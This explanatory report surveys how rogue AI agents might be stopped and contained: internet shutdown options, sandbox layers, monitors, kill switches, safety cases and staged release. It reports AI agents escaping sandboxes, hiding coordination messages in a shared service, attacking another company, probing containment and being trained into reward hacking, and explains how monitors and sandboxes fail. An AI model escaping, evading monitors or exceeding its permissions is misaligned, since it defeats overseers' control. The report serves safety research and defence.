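METR was less hopeful about finding the machines. According to Longterm Wiki, it argued that shutting down rogue agents would be impractical because of hidden clusters of processors. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website adds that an escaped superintelligence might run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers or move to a rogue state's data centre. Smaller copies would be easier to hide but probably less capable. An agent that a state chose to shelter would be harder to stop, because the people able to cut its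 power would not want to.

Payments are another weak point. Nobody can disable a blockchain wallet, but an agent can use its money only if someone will accept it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how websites could stop listing an agent's services and stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds, and calls this "quarantine rather than culling". Qu and colleagues propose letting authorities freeze or seize an agent's assets. In the earlier example, anything that raised the agent's costs or cut its income by more than $32 a week would stop it from covering its costs. The agent could still live off its savings for a while, and these measures would hardly affect an agent running on stolen machines. If investigators misidentified a wallet, they would freeze an innocent person's money.

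### Turning off the internet

If copies are already running all over the world, closing accounts one by one may be too slow. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The paper assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread globally, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

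One option is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of this system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers and their copies stopped, many computers would keep using saved records, but after about a day most attempts to look up a name would fail.

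People would then lose access to most websites, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses instead. Vermeer considers this more feasible than the other ways of shutting down the internet but doubts that it would hinder a clever AI much.

A second option is to disrupt routing. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach, and a small group of very large carriers connects nearly all of them. If all these carriers withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the American government would have to control nearly all of the carriers at once, and most are probably based abroad. Automated systems would also detect such a large disturbance and might reverse it. Vermeer thinks a very capable AI might find other routes through smaller or private networks.

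The third option is to disconnect the equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. No one could disconnect all of them quickly, but traffic is heavily concentrated, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most of it. Satellites, domestic connections and large companies' private cables would still work, so an AI could still communicate, but more slowly.

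All three options would do enormous damage, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and many industrial systems depend on the internet. A shutdown would make it harder for copies to spread and work together, but every copy that already had a machine and electricity could keep running. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and organise the search without the internet.

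### Last resorts

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion would create a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

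Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. An AI with backup power could then be better off than the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that people who know which data centres to target would do better to cut the power to them.

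Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about using AI against AI. One kind of program would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The defenders could run their programs in large data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could, which might give them a decisive advantage. But both ideas are speculative, and Vermeer worries that a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

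Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. This doesn't mean that nobody could stop a loose agent, because he deliberately leaves out anything that requires long negotiations with other countries, as well as local measures such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre. Local measures are the most likely to work while an agent has only a few copies. Vermeer recommends agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis, which would make more options available during one.

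### Deciding what to do in time

Gruetzemacher's proposed framework for such a plan separates accidents, in which AI systems interact too quickly or too closely for people to keep up, from cases in which a system deliberately works against human control.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker for AI would disconnect systems until people had investigated, and would leave them disconnected if it failed. Companies could install them now with little political difficulty.

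Against a hostile system, people would instead take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had confirmed that the threat was over. The framework has three classes of response:

- Class 0 is limited to local measures, up to the shutdown of a single data centre.
- Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity. It would probably affect billions of people by interrupting supplies of food, water and medical care.

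Gruetzemacher would generally not allow automatic breakers to trigger a Class 2 response, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face would have needed only a Class 0 response, but OpenAI first had to discover that its own agents were responsible. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so it would not have sped up that discovery. Responders also need to know whether a system is hostile to choose between a circuit breaker and escalation. OpenAI's agents were hard to classify because a faulty test had set them off, but they then knowingly attacked another company.

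*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND simulation in which participants rehearsed such decisions, playing the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response.

Gruetzemacher stresses the short period after a system gets out and before it has set up spare copies, when it still depends on machines that people can identify. This period also matters because a single copy is far more likely to die out than ten. Acting then is difficult politically as well as technically, because the best time to shut down a data centre is when the evidence that it is necessary is weakest.

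Even after a successful shutdown, inactive copies of a hostile system might remain and could start again when people restored the network. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate stage, and would save Vermeer's hunter programs for that stage because they do not immediately cut off anything the system needs. The surest method would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment before reconnecting anything, but Gruetzemacher doubts that a society would accept the cost unless the incident had already been close to an existential catastrophe.

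### What worms, botnets and The DAO suggest

People have fought self-copying programs since the early internet. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the internet. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected. He did not mean it to cause damage, but it copied itself onto the same machines so many times that they became unusable. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within about a day. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which delayed the repair instructions. A deliberate internet shutdown would cause the same kind of delay on a far larger scale.

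Morris could not recall his worm once it was spreading, and someone who released a self-copying agent would have the same problem. Recovery might not be as quick as it was with the worm, though. Every copy of the worm followed the same fixed instructions, so one remedy worked everywhere. Copies of an adaptive agent might adjust to the remedy, or might have changed so much that each needed a different one.

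Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is a closer comparison because its makers kept revising it. It infected millions of Windows computers, even though Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited the month before. Infected machines looked for new instructions at a list of domain names that changed every day. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to register or block the names in advance. When the makers increased the list from 250 names a day to 50,000, the group extended its work to more than 100 national domains.

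The group largely prevented the worm's makers from using the computers they had infected, but the worm remained on millions of machines for years. This is encouraging evidence that competitors and governments can cooperate against a spreading program, but it also shows that many owners will not repair their machines even when the repair is free.

Blocking domain names worked because Conficker's copies needed instructions from people. An agent that makes its own decisions would not need them, and it would not have to wait weeks or months for programmers to write its next version, as Conficker did. But a large model needs expensive servers, whose owners would soon notice someone else using them, while Conficker could run unnoticed on an office computer. Defenders will lose some of this advantage if smaller models become capable enough to survive by themselves.

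Police have had some success against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over several hundred servers behind a botnet called Emotet. In April, they used its own update system to delete the program from infected computers, but criminals had rebuilt the botnet by November.

Emotet was vulnerable because its copies took orders from central servers. Agents that each had their own wallet and made their own decisions wouldn't need such servers, but agents that work together may still depend on something shared. The Hugging Face agents coordinated through a message board, and their attack lost most of its force when the main coordinators stopped. Emotet's return is more worrying, because people rebuilt it in about ten months, and an agent that could obtain its own machines might need much less time.

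The best-known intervention on a blockchain is the 2016 rescue of The DAO, an investment fund that was run by a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. On 17 June, someone exploited a flaw in the contract's code and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, while Ethereum's developers and users argued about whether to change the blockchain itself. On 20 July, most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could recover it.

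*Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites the case to show how hard it is to halt even one contract, since doing so took a disputed change to the entire network. The case also disproves the claim that nobody can ever intervene on a blockchain. But the rescuers had unusual advantages: the stolen money could not move, everyone could see where it was, and Ethereum was only a year old. Some users rejected the change on principle and continued the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the money.

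Ethereum's users have been reluctant to change the blockchain again to recover funds. In November 2017, a faulty contract locked up more than 500,000 ether, and a proposal to release it failed the following year. A similar change could take the money in a rogue agent's wallet, if enough people agreed before the agent spent it. The change would not stop the processors running the agent's model, which are not part of the blockchain.

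## How are AI systems contained during training and testing, and does it hold?

An agent is easiest to stop before it leaves the machines where it started. Developers therefore try to contain a model while they train and test it, which is also when they know least about how it will behave.

### From untrusted programs to AI in a box

Computer scientists worked on containment long before any AI system needed it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A customer using a tax program, for example, doesn't want the program's author to learn her income. Lampson pointed out that a program could leak such a secret in unexpected ways, for instance by encoding it in the bill for its services. He used the term "covert channels" for routes that nobody designed to carry information.

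A program that cannot communicate cannot leak anything, but Lampson thought total isolation impractical because most programs rely on other programs. He proposed a rule that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that one too. OpenAI's test environment broke this rule in July 2026 because OpenAI had not isolated the shared service that supplied its agents with software packages.

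Researchers who worried about advanced AI faced a harder confinement problem, because the program might be cleverer than the people guarding it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It can affect the world outside its box when people act on its answers, for example by building a machine it designed.

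The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show in 2002 that the human guard is a weak point too. In two text conversations, he played an AI asking for its release and both times persuaded the person playing the guard to let it out. By his own account, he lost two of three later games. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check what changed the guards' minds, and five games between volunteers are weak evidence about how trained staff would respond.

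A container that lets no information out would be safe but useless. James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy eased this trade-off in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) by asking only for a container in which to run tests, since a system being tested need not do anything useful for the outside world. But the test has to be realistic enough to show how the system would behave with real tools, and that usually requires more connections. Babcock and his colleagues also warned that testing a very capable system may itself be dangerous, because the system might tamper with the test, copy itself over the internet or persuade its operators to do something unwise.

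### An impossibility proof and its limits

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can correctly decide in advance, for every AI system, whether it would do harm. Such a program would help if sandboxes leak.

Their proof depends on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no checker can always tell which a program will do. This is known as the halting problem. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that passes its own code to the checker, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

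Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm(R, D) always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether running program R on data D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody knows whether T will ever finish.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in a way that hurts nobody. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
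4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Therefore, using Harm to check HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title claims more than the proof establishes. The proof concerns a test of what a program would do, which isn't needed if the program runs on a sealed machine. If HaltHarm runs on a computer that can't affect anything outside it, step 3 fails because the program has no means of harming anyone. An engineer can then check the containment and ignore what the program is trying to do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Their proof holds whatever programs run on top of seL4, as long as the hardware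 works as described. But seL4 contains only about 8,700 lines of C code, far fewer than the software around an AI agent.

The proof also leaves open whether people can establish that a *particular* program is harmless. For example, a program with a one-hour time limit is certain to stop. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that can return "don't know", because it can approve the programs it can prove safe and reject all the others. Such a checker would currently reject almost every large language model, since nobody can prove much about their behaviour, but later research might change that.

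Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can perfectly detect every computer virus, but people have still found antivirus software useful. Similarly, the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues is a weak reason to give up on containment. The sandboxes of 2026 failed because of undiscovered software flaws and incorrect settings, which engineers can find and fix.

### Inside a modern sandbox

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more than one layer, but they shared a weak point. Both companies have since been adding layers, so that an agent that gets through one meets another.

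The innermost layer is the computer that the agent uses. Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs that share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core can expose everything else on the machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in its *Application Container Security Guide* (2017) that containers do not provide as clear a security boundary as virtual machines, each of which runs its own operating system on simulated hardware. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code. Virtual machines generally start more slowly and use more memory than containers, which adds up when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents. Nor are they enough by themselves. In July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

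Outbound network controls should stop an agent that has taken over its own machine from going further. OpenAI is restricting its research computers to a short list of approved destinations, and it bars high-risk work from reaching the live internet, even indirectly through another service. Two separate layers enforce the limits on this work, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a job from changing its own network limits.

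Two layers of containment are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer fails in 1% of runs and that an agent escapes when both fail together. If the failures are unrelated, the developer should expect one escape in 10,000 runs. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a service that both rely on, the developer should expect about 50. Escapes would be more frequent in both cases if agents shared their discoveries, because one agent's escape could help the others.

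Training and tests become less realistic when researchers restrict network access, because many of the tasks involve looking things up. OpenAI lets some jobs use a stored copy of web pages instead. But a task becomes impossible if the copy lacks a page it requires, and impossible tasks helped set off the July attack. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution before testing starts. Developers could also give agents less time, because OpenAI found that models became more likely to probe their sandboxes the longer they worked. But a shorter test may underestimate what a model can do.

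Each research job should have its own login, so that an agent can reach only what its job requires and investigators can tell which agent did what. OpenAI had given many jobs the same login for the service that supplied software packages, and that was enough for the agents to start leaving each other messages there. Separate logins mostly add administrative work, since researchers have to request access and update tools built for a shared login. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July the agents found another way to use the same service.

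Removing a login therefore does not make a service safe. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach, which puts Lampson's rule into practice. This prevents an agent from escaping a well-protected sandbox through a poorly protected service. Engineers have to rebuild convenient tools or do without them, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new standards as a whole brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

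Alarms are meant to catch failures that these barriers miss. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate job would use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. AI models also monitor the agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses reviewer models to look for deception and unauthorised actions. These models pass suspicious cases to an investigating agent that can reconstruct what happened. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

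False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains a real escape attempt, and that a monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, it will catch about 10 real attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Staff who find that 99 out of 100 alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

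After an alarm, someone needs a reliable way to stop the model. OpenAI announced a system for this, called Control Room, on 9 November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has its own identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The check therefore does not depend on each researcher's own code. Once someone cancels a job, the model will stop producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request, so a fault in it can halt research too. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running without the model. Presumably, so may any program that an agent has already started on somebody else's server.

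The last layer is people on call. In June, OpenAI's staff saw that agents were misusing the package service and let the test continue. Under the new rule, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect a problem, so the pause might come about an hour after detection. This would have been fast enough in July, when the break-in took hours, but it might not be for agents that work more quickly. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. The rule interrupts some research runs and requires people who understand the work to be available at all hours.

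### What the companies stopped and changed

OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing its most advanced models wherever a research job let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided what could resume, one kind of work at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its Astra model were waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

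Anthropic began a large security programme in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new features. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that other companies ran. Its own incidents happened in an outside tester's environment.

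Anthropic then paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers until it had rules for them. A sandbox should by default connect only to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers must state the limits of the exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as facts about the environment. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

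Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that recognises attempts to escape. It blocks the attempted action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier recognises the attempt, this is better than a rule for pausing within 30 minutes, which only limits harm that has already begun. Anthropic had to change the classifier before using it in training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks while it built the training version.

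### How the new defences have done

OpenAI tested its improved monitoring by replaying the record of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a big improvement on July, but the test was fairly easy because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it expanded the system.

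The escape of 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. Two months after OpenAI began rebuilding its defences, an error in the network settings let a model in training reach the live internet. Containment had failed, but the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

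OpenAI has also set its strongest models to attack their own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which the company published on 23 October, reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other. Such tests are meant to find flaws while they are still harmless, so these results are not a failure like the September escape. But they show that defences OpenAI had already strengthened still had holes. These models can find only the flaws within their ability, and the next model may be able to find others.

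By November, OpenAI was arguing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, given the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It also wrote that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone". Total isolation, which Lampson dismissed as impractical, has thus become OpenAI's policy, but only for training. When employees use a finished model for practical work, they give it access to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

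Anthropic's record is mixed too. It searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had exploited incorrect settings, but without compromising anything outside. This is reassuring about the sandboxes, but less so about how carefully people configure them. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest of Anthropic's outside incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the period before the changes, when Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts after a test had ended.

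### Making the case before training starts

Each of these layers can fail, so someone has to judge whether they are good enough together. Other industries use a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to convince a regulator that they have identified and controlled the major hazards.

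*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

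The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. A simple safety case built on these might make three claims:

1. Training gives the model little reason to attack its surroundings.
2. If the model tries to get out, the sandbox will hold.
3. If the sandbox fails, people will stop the model before it does serious harm.

To support the first claim, a developer would have to show that it does not reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends having both AI agents and people check training tasks, and penalising models that try to exploit the test environment. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that avoiding rewards for cheating matters a great deal. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended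 to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring, and it found problems in more than 10% of them.

The first claim is still hard to establish, because a model may seem well behaved until it meets an unusual situation. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in the summer. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

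For the second claim, OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. For the third, it recommends live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that under the guidelines staff would write down their objections in advance, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run. It suggests adding the board and some technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

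The newsletter's more important objection is that OpenAI should count an attempted escape as an incident even when the sandbox stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt supports the second claim but is evidence against the first, and a company that records only successful escapes would miss that evidence. The newsletter also doubts that even the complete list of measures would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though it considers the list far better than current practice.

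Safety cases can also fail when the people writing them already assume the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe. AI companies could make the same mistake, and they face added pressure when an expensive training run is waiting for approval.

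Raj reports that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety case in Control Room. This makes it harder to treat the safety case as a formality to complete later, but OpenAI still writes and approves its own cases, whereas an oil company has to satisfy a regulator.

### Who checks the walls?

Almost all the evidence about the new defences comes from the companies that built them. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room, and no figures on how often staff have used it or intervened because of a false alarm. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

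Official guidance covers parts of the problem. The American guide to containers deals with ordinary software, which does not try to escape. The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxing toolkit, published in August 2025, is more relevant. Testers using it decide separately how far to isolate an agent's tools, the machine it runs on and its network. But some tests require internet access. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 that access in the test where the model took unauthorised actions, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

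OpenAI moved towards outside scrutiny on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against the company, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. These questions are more relevant to the first and third claims of a safety case than to whether the sandbox holds.

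Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

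## How is access to a powerful system widened in stages?

A model that never leaves its sandbox is of little use, so developers usually widen access gradually. They start with their own employees, then add a few outside organisations, then paying customers and the general public. The developer can recall the model at any of these steps, but not after publishing the weights.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

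In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it, with 124 million weights. It worried that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion, to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own replica of the full model before OpenAI released the original.

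OpenAI could not reverse any of those steps, because it published the weights each time. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a service on its own machines. Toby Shevlane named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). People use the model without receiving its weights, and the developer decides who may use it and for what, and can change those decisions later. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, set out the range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from fully closed models through hosted ones to models that anyone can download.

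*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, lists measures short of a full shutdown for a developer whose checks have missed something. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a feature or forbid a use. Microsoft had already limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five exchanges in February 2023, after the chatbot became hostile in long conversations. Such measures work only on a model that the developer hosts.

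### What each step gives away

OpenAI now divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move outwards. External deployment usually has several steps of its own. Companies sometimes merge or skip some of them, but the full sequence looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the developer should check first | Who can still stop the model | What nobody can undo |
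|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in a sandbox | Whether the sandbox holds and someone is watching | The developer | Nothing, unless the model gets out |
| Internal deployment | Whether the model stays within its instructions | The developer | Leaks of company secrets, and any harm to outsiders |
| Selected partners | Dangerous abilities, and who the partners are | The developer, or a government that orders it to | What the partners have learned from the model |
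| Paid access | Whether the safeguards resist misuse | The same, and cloud companies on their own platforms | Attacks that customers have carried out with its help |
| General access | Whether safeguards and monitoring work for millions of people | The same | The same, on a larger scale |
| Open weights | What the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards | Each holder, for their own copy | The release itself |

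Even with a hosted model, the developer cannot take back the answers customers receive. Some customers use those answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

Each step can reveal faults that the previous one missed, because the model handles more tasks. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If partners then give the model 50,000 tasks, the chance rises to more than 99%. The developer can then repair the fault before public release, when 10 million tasks would trigger it about 1,000 times.

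This assumes that partners use the model much as the public would, which is often wrong. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 20 organisations approved by Washington received GPT-5.6 Sol first, in June 2026. Partners like these may well find accidental faults, but they are the least likely to try to misuse the model, so their good experience is weak evidence about what criminals could do with it.

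For models that are good at finding security flaws, a partner stage is also meant to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to more customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI had already used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker had begun to release repairs. A head start protects people only if they install the repairs before attackers catch up. The owners of computers infected by Conficker often didn't install a repair that was free.

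### When a model needs stronger safeguards

To decide when a model has become too capable for its existing safeguards, several companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

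The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since an attacker might get past the refusals.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways in which it could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguards work.
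4. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards such a model needs, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

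That instruction is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI writes the standards itself and can resume development once it has written them and judged its safeguards good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also sets no level at which a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources makes stronger safeguards compulsory. OpenAI studies this ability as a "research category", though it is the one that matters most on a network nobody controls.

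### Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

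Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required this slowdown, although the framework's own word is "halt". OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, or that it specified the stricter rules at once. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

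OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first it had given any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

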